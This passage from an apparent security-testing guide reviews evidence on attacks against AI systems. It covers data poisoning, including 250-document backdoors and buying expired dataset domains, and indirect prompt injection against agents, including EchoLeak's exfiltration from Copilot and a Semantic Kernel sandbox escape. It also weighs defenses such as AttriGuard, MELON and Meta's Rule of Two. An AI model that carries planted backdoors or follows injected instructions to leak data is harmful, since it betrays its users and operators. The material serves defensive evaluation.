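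Scans with broader criteria produce much larger numbers. The security company Protect AI has scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1.3%, thousands of times the share that Düzgün found. Düzgün counted only models that contained an actual attack, whereas a file can be unsafe because it can run code, even if its author meant no harm.

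The 2,428 downloads also don't show how many people's computers were infected, a number that is unknown and could be far smaller. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who fetched them before November 26 got a template that would never print the command. Users of the versions that could print it then had to run the command or give an agent permission to do so. Downloads continued until Hugging Face removed the models, and Faisal reports a later count of 2,807.

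The low count is weakest as evidence about targeted attacks, because an attacker targeting one company can publish a single model tailored to what that company is looking for, and perhaps send an engineer the link. A tester who claims such an attack is feasible should show how the company chooses its models, since the attacker can clearly publish one.

### Buying a place in the training data

An attacker who alters training data can change the model without needing the victim to download the wrong file. The developer trains the model on the altered data, signs it and publishes it under its own name, and everyone who uses it gets the same weights. The difficulty is getting the altered data into the training set.

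Many early studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker could already modify the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money or skill could do so. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so users download the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names later expire, and anyone can then buy one and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterward. The buyer can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

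Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60 a year. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served no images, but over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

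To test whether an attacker could poison a model by buying domains that host its training images, researchers trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. All of these images came from domains they could have bought for $1,000 altogether. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a separate test, it made a safety filter wrongly label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

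For text, the paper examined Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on official copies of the whole site, which Wikipedia produced twice a month. Wikipedia copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could change an article just before it was copied. The change would remain in the copy even after volunteers corrected the live page.

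Carlini and colleagues searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them and found none. They proposed that datasets include a hash of each image, so that users can reject any that have changed, and that Wikipedia delay or randomize its copying. But a strict hash check also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M no longer matched the originals, and none of the changed sites that the researchers sampled appeared malicious. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks, but newer datasets in the study still came without them.

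These prices and procedures date from 2022 and 2023, so a tester should measure the dataset that the developer uses now. They apply only to public data. If a company trains on its own records, the attacker usually has to break in first, as in the attack path that Bitton and colleagues found through a web server and a database.

### Why 250 documents changed the estimate

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. In an earlier study, for example, Zhang and others planted backdoors in language models by controlling 0.1% of the text. On that view, large models are relatively safe because they train on so much text that an outsider couldn't supply even a tiny percentage of it.

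*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this view. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Following common practice, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and the researchers trained every combination three times.

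Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

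A short calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. If an attacker has to control a share *r* of a training set of *T* tokens, and each document has *L* tokens, the number of documents required is:

*N* = *r* × *T* / *L*

The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens. The table applies the formula with *r* = 0.1%. The last row uses an estimate that Carlini and colleagues cite for a model with 500 billion parameters.

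| Training text | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents that sufficed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 |
| 11 trillion tokens | About 6.5 million | Not tested |

An outsider would struggle to place 155,000 documents, let alone millions, but one person could write 250 web pages. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as training sets grow, a larger training set helps the attacker, because it draws on more places where someone could plant text. A tester can therefore no longer dismiss poisoning by assuming the attacker would need a sizable fraction of the web.

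Souly and colleagues also trained a partly finished model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples it had seen, not on their share. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Hillel and colleagues likewise found that the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share.

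These results don't prove that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated behavior. Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and they leave open whether an agent would need more examples to learn a harmful action that depends on context. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyzes poisoning mathematically in a simplified setting and finds that its effect scales differently in different regimes. The number of documents needed may therefore stay nearly constant only under some conditions.

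### Getting through filtering and later training

Souly and colleagues began their experiments with the poisoned documents already in the training set. They assumed an attacker who could alter a fixed number of training examples in any way, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They rely on Carlini and colleagues for the claim that outsiders can alter public training data.

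Before a model can learn from a planted web page, the developer's crawler has to visit the page, and the page has to survive filters that remove duplicates, spam and low-quality text. If only a fraction *q* of the planted pages survives, the attacker has to plant about 250/*q* of them. That is 2,500 pages if one in ten survives, and 250,000 if one in a thousand does. These numbers are back in the range that used to make poisoning look impractical, although they still don't grow with the size of the dataset. Developers seldom publish their filters in enough detail for outsiders to estimate *q*.

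The documents in this study would probably have fared badly against quality filters, which are designed to remove text like a page ending in several hundred random tokens. An attacker who wants a different behavior could write documents that look normal. The poisoned examples in the fine-tuning experiments, for instance, were readable questions and answers.

Filters for poisoned data may not solve the problem either, because they would have to find only 250 documents. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for datasets of images and text. When the attacker controlled 20% of the data, the filter removed 20.07% of the dataset, including every poisoned example, and the attack success rate fell from 99.20% to 4.00%. But the paper acknowledges that its method can miss small sets of poisoned examples, so a developer can't assume that a filter tested against 20% poisoning will also work against 0.00016%.

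Poison that enters the model also has to survive the rest of its training. Souly and colleagues kept training some of their language-switching models on clean text, and the backdoors slowly weakened, at rates that depended on how the poison had entered. The study didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers use to make a new model helpful and safe. The earlier findings it cites are inconclusive. Zhang and others found that backdoors producing gibberish persisted, but only tested models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and others found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but hadn't introduced them during the initial training.

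*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests a more realistic attack. The attack places poison in public discussions, where an outsider could plausibly post, to make a model prefer one named entity over another. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in a small model of 65 million parameters. After instruction training, which teaches the model to answer requests, 7.4 points remained, or about 40% of the effect. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

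This is encouraging for developers of large models, but it may not hold for backdoors. Later training on ordinary answers may correct a preference because the preference affects those answers, but the training examples probably never contain the trigger that a backdoor depends on. The study also set the amount of poison as a percentage, so it can't show whether a fixed number of posts would have the same effect on a larger model.

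Even a backdoor that survives does nothing until its trigger reaches the deployed model. To harm somebody else, the attacker has to put the trigger in something the system reads on that person's behalf, such as an email or a web page. In the security assistant example, an intruder could put the trigger in a filename. The assistant might then produce an unreadable summary of the alert, which would probably prompt an analyst to look at the alert directly. A backdoor that made the assistant write a reassuring, plausible summary would be much more useful to the intruder, but nobody has shown that 250 documents could teach a model to do that.

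## Does assuming unlimited manipulation weaken a claim?

Under the arbitrary-manipulation assumption, an attacker can change some part of a system however they like. That part can be the inputs, the environment an agent reads, or the training data and weights. Souly and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who could alter some of the training examples in any way. Researchers often make assumptions like this to save time or to study the worst case.

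An attacker with unlimited control of inputs can submit anything. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023), a paper on making classifiers harder to fool, assumes an attacker who can modify samples of any class in any way. Real attackers usually have to keep something intact. For example, a spam message still has to advertise the product. An attacker with unlimited control of the environment can rewrite every email, web page and tool result that an agent reads, but a real outsider may control only one page. An attacker with unlimited control of data or weights can edit the developer's own files, but most outsiders can only publish something and hope that the developer collects it.

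Assuming unlimited manipulation strengthens a claim that a defense works but weakens a claim that an attacker can penetrate a system. The same experiment can therefore be good evidence that the defense works and poor evidence that an attacker could penetrate the system.

### One experiment, two claims

Let *R* be everything a real attacker could do to a system, *A* everything the assumed attacker could do, and *V* the actions that would make the system violate its operational objective. If the assumed attacker can do everything the real one can, *R* is a subset of *A*, and it follows that:

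if *A* ∩ *V* = ∅, then *R* ∩ *V* = ∅

If nothing the assumed attacker can do causes a violation, then nothing the real attacker can do causes one either. But if the assumed attacker succeeds, it may have used an action that the real attacker can't take.

Testers might rewrite everything the assistant that triages security alerts reads, including internal playbooks and analysts' comments, and find that it still escalates every serious incident. That result is reassuring about outsiders, who can only do things like choose filenames and publish web pages. If the assistant instead misses an incident after the testers forge a playbook telling it to ignore that kind of alert, they have shown that the playbooks need protection, but not that an outsider can suppress an alert. They would show that too if they then found a run in which a planted filename was enough on its own, because an outsider could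 have planted it.

Defenders have good reason to assume a very strong attacker, because random testing seldom finds rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker who looks for it might find it quickly.

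Even so, they limit the attacker. No defense of this kind survives an attacker who can flip bits in the model's weights, so a test that allowed this couldn't distinguish good defenses from bad ones. They also ask researchers who attack a published defense to stay within its threat model. If a defense claims to resist one kind of change, an attack that uses another kind may show that the defense has limited practical value, but it doesn't refute the claim.

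The reassuring half of the argument has weak points too. Testers can't try everything in *A*, so they can report only that the attacks they tried failed. They may also be wrong that *R* is a subset of *A*. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained models to resist artificial attacks, which ignored whether the altered input could exist in reality, and then tested them against realistic attacks. The artificial attacks were appealing because they were fast. In the malware tests, one took 0.002 seconds per example, compared with about 45 seconds for a realistic attack.

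The training protected a detector of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) but gave text and malware classifiers little or no protection. For malware, the artificial examples stayed much closer to the originals than the realistic ones did, and differed from them in other ways. The artificial attacker was therefore not stronger in every respect, even though it ignored real-world constraints. The study concerns training rather than testing, but a tester who calls an assumed attacker "stronger" should check for the same problem.

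### Knowing the design is not controlling it

Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Designs tend to become known, and as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, a defense that relies on secrecy is at risk once the secret gets out. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that in a compelling threat model, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it.

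The principle allows some secrets. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues generally accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. An encryption key and random numbers that a defense generates anew for each input both qualify. A fixed set of random numbers that the defense adds to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the numbers.

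*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* cites Kerckhoffs's principle to justify giving its attacker complete knowledge of the model. It also assumes that the attacker can change inputs without limit. The principle doesn't support this separate assumption, because it covers only what the attacker knows.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, distinguish what an attacker knows from what the attacker controls. They tested Progent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against rules. Their attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text and knows how the defense works, but can't alter the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defense in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. If the attacker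 could have edited the rules, the outcome would have been obvious in advance. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack template, so it is only modest evidence that Progent would resist a more determined attacker.

Assuming extra knowledge also weakens a penetration claim less than assuming extra control. Suppose a tester uses a chatbot's weights to find a sentence that gets an undeserved refund. Ordinary users don't have the weights, but any of them can type the sentence if they come across it. If the tester edited the system prompt instead, an ordinary user couldn't do the same, whatever they knew. In the first case, the tester still has to explain how a user would get the sentence. Working it out on another model may fail, as it usually did when Hofer and colleagues tried this against GPT-5.

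### What a "realistic" attacker can still do

Indirect prompt injection is harder to judge because researchers may assume that the attacker can write in more places, and knows more, than a real attacker would. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that reruns each step of an agent's work with a version of the outside content that is less able to steer the agent. The defense blocks any tool call that the agent doesn't repeat in the rerun.

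The paper describes two attackers. The "realistic" attacker doesn't know how the agent or its defenses work, what task the user has set, or what happens during the run. The "adaptive" attacker knows all of this and can revise the planted text after seeing how the defense responds. The paper treats the adaptive attacker as unlikely in the real world and includes it as a stress test.

Both attackers can put any text into the results of tool calls, potentially at any step and at several steps of the same task, but neither can change the user's request, the system prompt or the weights. "Realistic" therefore describes what the attacker knows, not where the attacker can write. An outsider with one web page has less control than either attacker.

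He and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on 61 cases from AgentDojo, with up to 200 attempts at each. It beat AttriGuard in four cases (6.56%) when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 and in six (9.84%) when it ran on Llama 3.3. The other defenses they tested failed in 24.59% to 81.97% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes against AttriGuard.

This is good evidence for the defense, since an attacker who knew everything about the agent usually failed. The four successes on Gemini are weak evidence that a stranger could penetrate it, because the attacker knew the user's task and could watch a private session. The highest failure rate, 81.97%, belonged to a defense called MELON. That result is a reason not to rely on MELON against people who have studied it, but it doesn't mean that four in five emails from strangers would get through. (The same caution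 applies to the success rates from Gray Swan's competition.)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, criticize earlier work that lets the attacker change an agent's environment at will, citing the paper that introduced DataSentinel, a detector for prompt injections. They accept that this assumption helps to validate defenses, but argue that it overstates what attackers can do and misrepresents real-world performance. They limit their own attacker to realistic places, such as web pages and inbox messages. This is sensible, but they offer no rule for deciding which places are realistic, so testers still have to find out who can write what in the system they are testing.

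Wang and colleagues allowed more attacker effort by training a separate attacker against each model they tested. By the end of training, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against their own model and more than 60% of the time against a rival, Meta SecAlign. Limiting where attackers can write while letting them try hard is a good combination, because an outsider could then plant any text that works.

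### Changes that have to leave a working file

Malware detection illustrates the limits on real inputs. A detector typically converts a program into numbers, called features, that record properties such as which functions the program calls. A researcher can change those numbers at will, but an attacker needs a program that produces the new numbers and still does its job, and such a program may not exist.

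*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four kinds of limits on such attacks. The attacker must be able to make the changes, the program must keep working, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any cleaning or filtering before the model. The paper describes an earlier attack that only added entries to an Android app's manifest, a file that declares the permissions the app wants, among other things. A simple check for unused permissions could have removed those entries.

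An attack that respects all four limits supports a much stronger claim. Pierazzi and colleagues built one that automatically transplants code into an app, and tested it with a collection of 170,000 Android apps. Even within those limits, the attack took only minutes per app and evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it.

Language models accept almost any text, so these limits matter less for prompt injection. A web page can contain anything, whereas a filename chosen by an intruder has to be valid on the victim's computer. The page needs to look plausible only if a person is likely to read it.

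Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. They may well be right about images, because people can alter an image in many ways without spoiling it. But a tester shouldn't assume the same about models whose inputs, such as programs, stop working when someone changes the wrong part.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

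*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the attackers assumed in research papers with the access that 271 people working on AI in industry reported for their own systems. The study covered six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion (inputs that mislead a trained model), model stealing, and two attacks that reveal facts about the training data. Each was possible against at least one system in the sample, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more access than these companies gave.

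Only 6.6% of respondents said their training data was open to third parties, and 71.6% said it wasn't. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%.

Researchers also assumed that attackers could alter a large share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues cite a review of 16 poisoning papers, of which 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Among the respondents, 30.3% took no training data from public sources and another 20.4% took less than 10%. An attacker who could only plant material in public sources could not have altered enough data to carry out those attacks on either group.

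This criticism of the older experiments is fair, but it doesn't prove that poisoning is impractical. Souly and colleagues later poisoned models with a far smaller share of the data. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) also fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker might reach them through the original model without touching their data.

The table shows how many queries attacks needed, according to two earlier research reviews, and how many the respondents allowed. The remaining 19.1% of respondents didn't answer.

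| Number of queries | Black-box evasion papers that needed this many | Model-stealing papers that needed this many | Respondents who allowed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | Not applicable | Not applicable | 15.6% |

The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries and about 24% allowed at least 1,000 (summed across rows). Only 4.8% set their limit between 100 and 1,000, but the attacks also work wherever the limit is higher. The bigger obstacle for attackers is that more than a third of respondents allowed no queries at all.

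The survey ran from April to July 2023, so it reflects AI in industry before agents were common. Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and most respondents came from Europe and North America. Only 201 of the 271 respondents answered every question. The paper's margin of error of about 6% assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher. The figures are useful for judging research as a whole, but a tester with a particular client can ask the client what outsiders can reach or, better still, check it directly.

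### How attackers behaved before AI agents

Older evidence from industry also suggests that researchers and attackers worked differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents three case studies. Its title refers to a common research method that uses a model's internal calculations to work out how to change an input.

For example, Facebook's system for stopping spam had four layers. It checked for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behavior, and finally checked the content of the post. Many research papers tested a content classifier alone and let the attacker query it freely, which assumes that the attacker has already gotten past the other three layers. Blocked spammers typically couldn't tell which layer had caught them.

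Another case involves a security company's detector for phishing pages, fake login pages that steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 pages that the detector could not classify confidently in July 2022, and stopped after finding 100 that looked like attempts to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring a logo, cropping it or leaving out the company's name. Nothing suggested that they had used the researchers' methods, though Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule it out. A page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the 4,600, because the detector would have classified it as safe with high confidence. The study is therefore better evidence that simple tricks were common than that sophisticated attacks were absent.

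The last case is a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winning team of two used the fewest queries, 320, but took 42 days. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and took 12 days. So an attack that uses fewer queries, the usual measure of efficiency in research, can take far more of the attacker's time.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that reviewers demand near-perfect defenses while accepting attacks that depend on unexplained access. Their example is a 2023 paper about hiding improper access to hospital records. In that paper, the attacker is a nurse or doctor who knows the inner workings of the hospital's detection model and some or all of its access log. The attacker makes ordinary-looking requests to hide the improper one.

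Eykholt and colleagues ask how medical staff would get access to a security model that the IT department presumably runs. They also calculate that an attacker who knows 30% of one week's log knows about 24,700 requests, while a physician who works all seven days sees about 140 patients. The attacker could learn more by watching colleagues, but hardly enough to close that gap. When the attacker had only partial knowledge of the log, the success rate fell from 100% to 25% for the covering requests, but only from 77% to 70% for the target record.

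Someone in IT could help the attacker, but that person could bypass the detection model altogether. Whenever a test assumes that an attacker has a lot of access, testers can ask whether that attacker would still need the attack.

### Why testers should not assume a weak attacker

Assuming too little manipulation is also a mistake, because it can make a weak defense look strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which typically used a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defense. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's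 request after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. It did very well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adapted attacks beat it more than 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a detector's confidence score. They say they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break, so their success rates don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The results do show that a low success rate for known attacks is poor evidence that a defense has closed an attack path.

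Testers can find out how much a finding depends on generous assumptions by removing them one at a time and repeating the attack. For example, MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. An automated search succeeded against MELON 95% of the time with full knowledge of this design and 76% of the time without it. The claim that MELON can be bypassed therefore doesn't depend heavily on assuming that the attacker knows the design.

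DataSentinel was designed under the threat model that Wang and colleagues criticize as too generous to the attacker. It also failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, although their attacker was much more limited and only added text to the start of the input.

Human attackers did better than automated methods in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information about the target, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the scenarios. The participants' success strengthens a penetration claim because they needed no special access, though 500 people can put in far more effort than most attackers can. The gap between human and automated attacks also makes the good result for AttriGuard less reassuring, because He and colleagues adapted their attack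 from this automated search and didn't report a test with human attackers.

Access that looks unrealistic at the start of an attack may become realistic later, because secrets can leak. Eykholt and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which supplies facial recognition to law enforcement, left its private code and credentials exposed on a misconfigured server. An attacker who found them could have downloaded information about the model and used it to design attacks. Before the leak, assuming in a threat model that an outsider had this information would have seemed far-fetched.

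Attackers can also build up access in stages, as a case involving the email security company Proofpoint shows. Its spam filter put the model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent the service many emails, collected the scores and used them to train their own copy of the model, without access to the original weights. They had complete access to the copy, so they could use white-box methods on it to design emails that got past the real filter. Testers who start from a later stage, as in an assumed breach test, need evidence that an attacker could reach that stage. In the Proofpoint case, the evidence was the scores in the email headers.

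## Which deployment constraints defeat an attack path?

An attacker with realistic access may still fail because of a deployment constraint, which is a feature of the system in production, such as a permission, a filter or a rate limit, that blocks, weakens or contains an attack. System owners often cite one in response to a tester's claim that the system can be penetrated. The tester then has to decide whether the constraint refutes the claim or only makes the attack rarer or less harmful.

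### What a constraint can do

A deployment constraint can remove the attacker's reach, lower the chance of success, limit the consequences, or detect the attack afterwards. Only removing the attacker's reach makes a path infeasible. An attack through planted content succeeds only if the attacker can write the content, the system reads it and follows it, and the resulting action is allowed. A constraint that removes the attacker's reach makes one of these four conditions impossible, so the attack can't succeed.

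The other kinds of constraint change how likely or how severe the attack is. A filter that catches 95% of planted texts lets one in twenty through, and an attacker may be able to keep trying. A $50 limit on refunds caps the loss from each fraudulent refund but doesn't make fraud less likely. An alert after the fact may help the owner undo the damage or stop the next attempt, but it doesn't prevent the first success.

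Microsoft (2025) groups its defenses against indirect prompt injection by whether they prevent an attack, detect it or limit its impact. It also separates probabilistic defenses from deterministic ones, which apply a fixed rule every time. Only a deterministic constraint can put a target out of an attacker's reach, but a fixed rule can still leave a gap.

The table places six common constraints in this scheme.

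| Constraint | Usual effect | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Remove reach if the harmful action needs a tool the model can't call | Only limit the consequences if a permitted tool can do some of the harm |
| Human confirmation | Lowers the chance of success | Has no effect on harmful actions that don't need confirmation |
| Content filters | Lower the chance of success | Help much less if the attacker can test texts against the filter |
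| Rate limits | Lower the chance of success over many attempts | Remove reach if the attack needs more attempts than the attacker can get from all their accounts |
| Account checks | Remove reach for attackers who would have to log in | Have no effect on content that outsiders plant |
| Network isolation | Removes reach for attackers outside the network | Fails if something inside carries their content or requests across the boundary |

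A constraint's effect also depends on the operational objective. If an email assistant can't send anything out, an outsider can't use it to leak messages. But if the objective is that its summaries mention every urgent email, this restriction doesn't help, because the attacker only needs a summary to leave one out.

An account check doesn't stop a confused deputy, because its credential is valid even when the agent is following instructions from an untrusted source. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorized to take there.

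Network isolation can fail for a similar reason. In June, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on AutoGen Studio, an open-source tool for prototyping agents. The tool relied on a boundary to keep outsiders away from services on the developer's machine. An agent browsing the web from that machine was already inside the boundary, so a malicious page could use the agent to reach those services.

Detection relies on logs and alerts, which can miss an attack made up of normal actions. The Hacker News (2026) reports on Microsoft research in which a doctored tool description made an agent hand company data to an outsider. Every step looked routine, so a default setup might have raised no alarm. Logs can also miss an attack that happens outside the systems they cover. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research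 agent that let a malicious email extract data from a connected Gmail inbox. The data left from the service's servers, so the victim's browser and company computers might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

### EchoLeak: several constraints that failed together

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their organization's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyzes the attack and the defenses it got past.

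Only members of the organization could use Copilot, so the attacker, an outsider, couldn't ask it anything. But when an employee asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded the address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, though they did have to use Copilot in a way that retrieved the email.

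Three constraints should have stopped this attack on Copilot, but the researchers got past all of them. A classifier looked for planted instructions, so they worded the email as a normal message to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, so they used a type of link it didn't recognize. The interface could load content only from approved addresses, but they found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data could leave through it.

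The classifier and the link filter could only make the attack less likely to succeed, because they depended on recognizing it. The list of approved addresses restricted where the employee's software could connect, but not where the approved services could, so an attacker could still reach other addresses through those services. Testing such a list requires finding out what an attacker can make each approved service do.

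Several defenses together don't necessarily form a strong barrier. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have given a poor estimate of this email's chance of getting through, because the Aim researchers designed it to pass all three.

An earlier Copilot flaw required the victim to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a phishing email could make Copilot gather sensitive information and put it into that link. The flaw was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. Needing a click made the attack less likely to succeed, but less than a year after the fix, EchoLeak worked without one.

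Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. The case is strong evidence that the path existed in a widely used product, but not that criminals used it. To claim a similar path today, a tester has to find a new one.

### How tools set an attacker's reach

After a model follows text planted by an attacker, the tools it can call largely determine what the attacker can do. Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents, in a May 7 post. It concluded that the tools a developer exposes define how far an attacker can get, and that the model is not a security boundary. Testers should therefore assume that an attacker can choose any value the model passes to a tool.

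One flaw was in a Semantic Kernel search tool, which inserted the model's search terms into program code and ran it after checking the code against a list of forbidden names. Microsoft's researchers got around the check with names that weren't on the list, and made a demonstration agent start a program on its host computer. The attack could work only if the deployment used a version of the Python package before 1.39.4, had the search tool connected to one particular kind of data store with default settings, and gave the attacker a way to influence the agent's input. A tester can't tell whether these conditions hold just from knowing that a company uses Semantic Kernel.

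The other flaw let an attacker bypass a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code without endangering the host computer. The developers had accidentally let the model call a helper function that copied files from the sandbox to the host. Without breaking the sandbox's isolation, an attacker who could inject instructions could make the agent write a malicious file there and then copy it to a place where the host would later run it.

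Microsoft fixed the search tool mainly by permitting only operations known to be safe, instead of trying to list every dangerous one. For the sandbox, it removed the copying function from the model's tools, which by its account "breaks the entire attack chain". The model might still follow an attacker's text, but it can no longer call the function, so that path is blocked. Training the model to refuse such instructions would only have made the attack less likely to succeed.

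### The Rule of Two

Developers can also remove reach by not giving an agent a dangerous combination of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a rule for doing this until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
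- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's private mail. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run it where there is no sensitive data (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). An agent can also change which of these properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

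The rule extends Simon Willison's earlier "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it also covers attacks that change things rather than steal data. But he objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can't change anything that matters to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

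Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule stricter than it first appears. If B includes every system where a change could do serious harm, any agent that reads outside content and can make such a change has all three properties.

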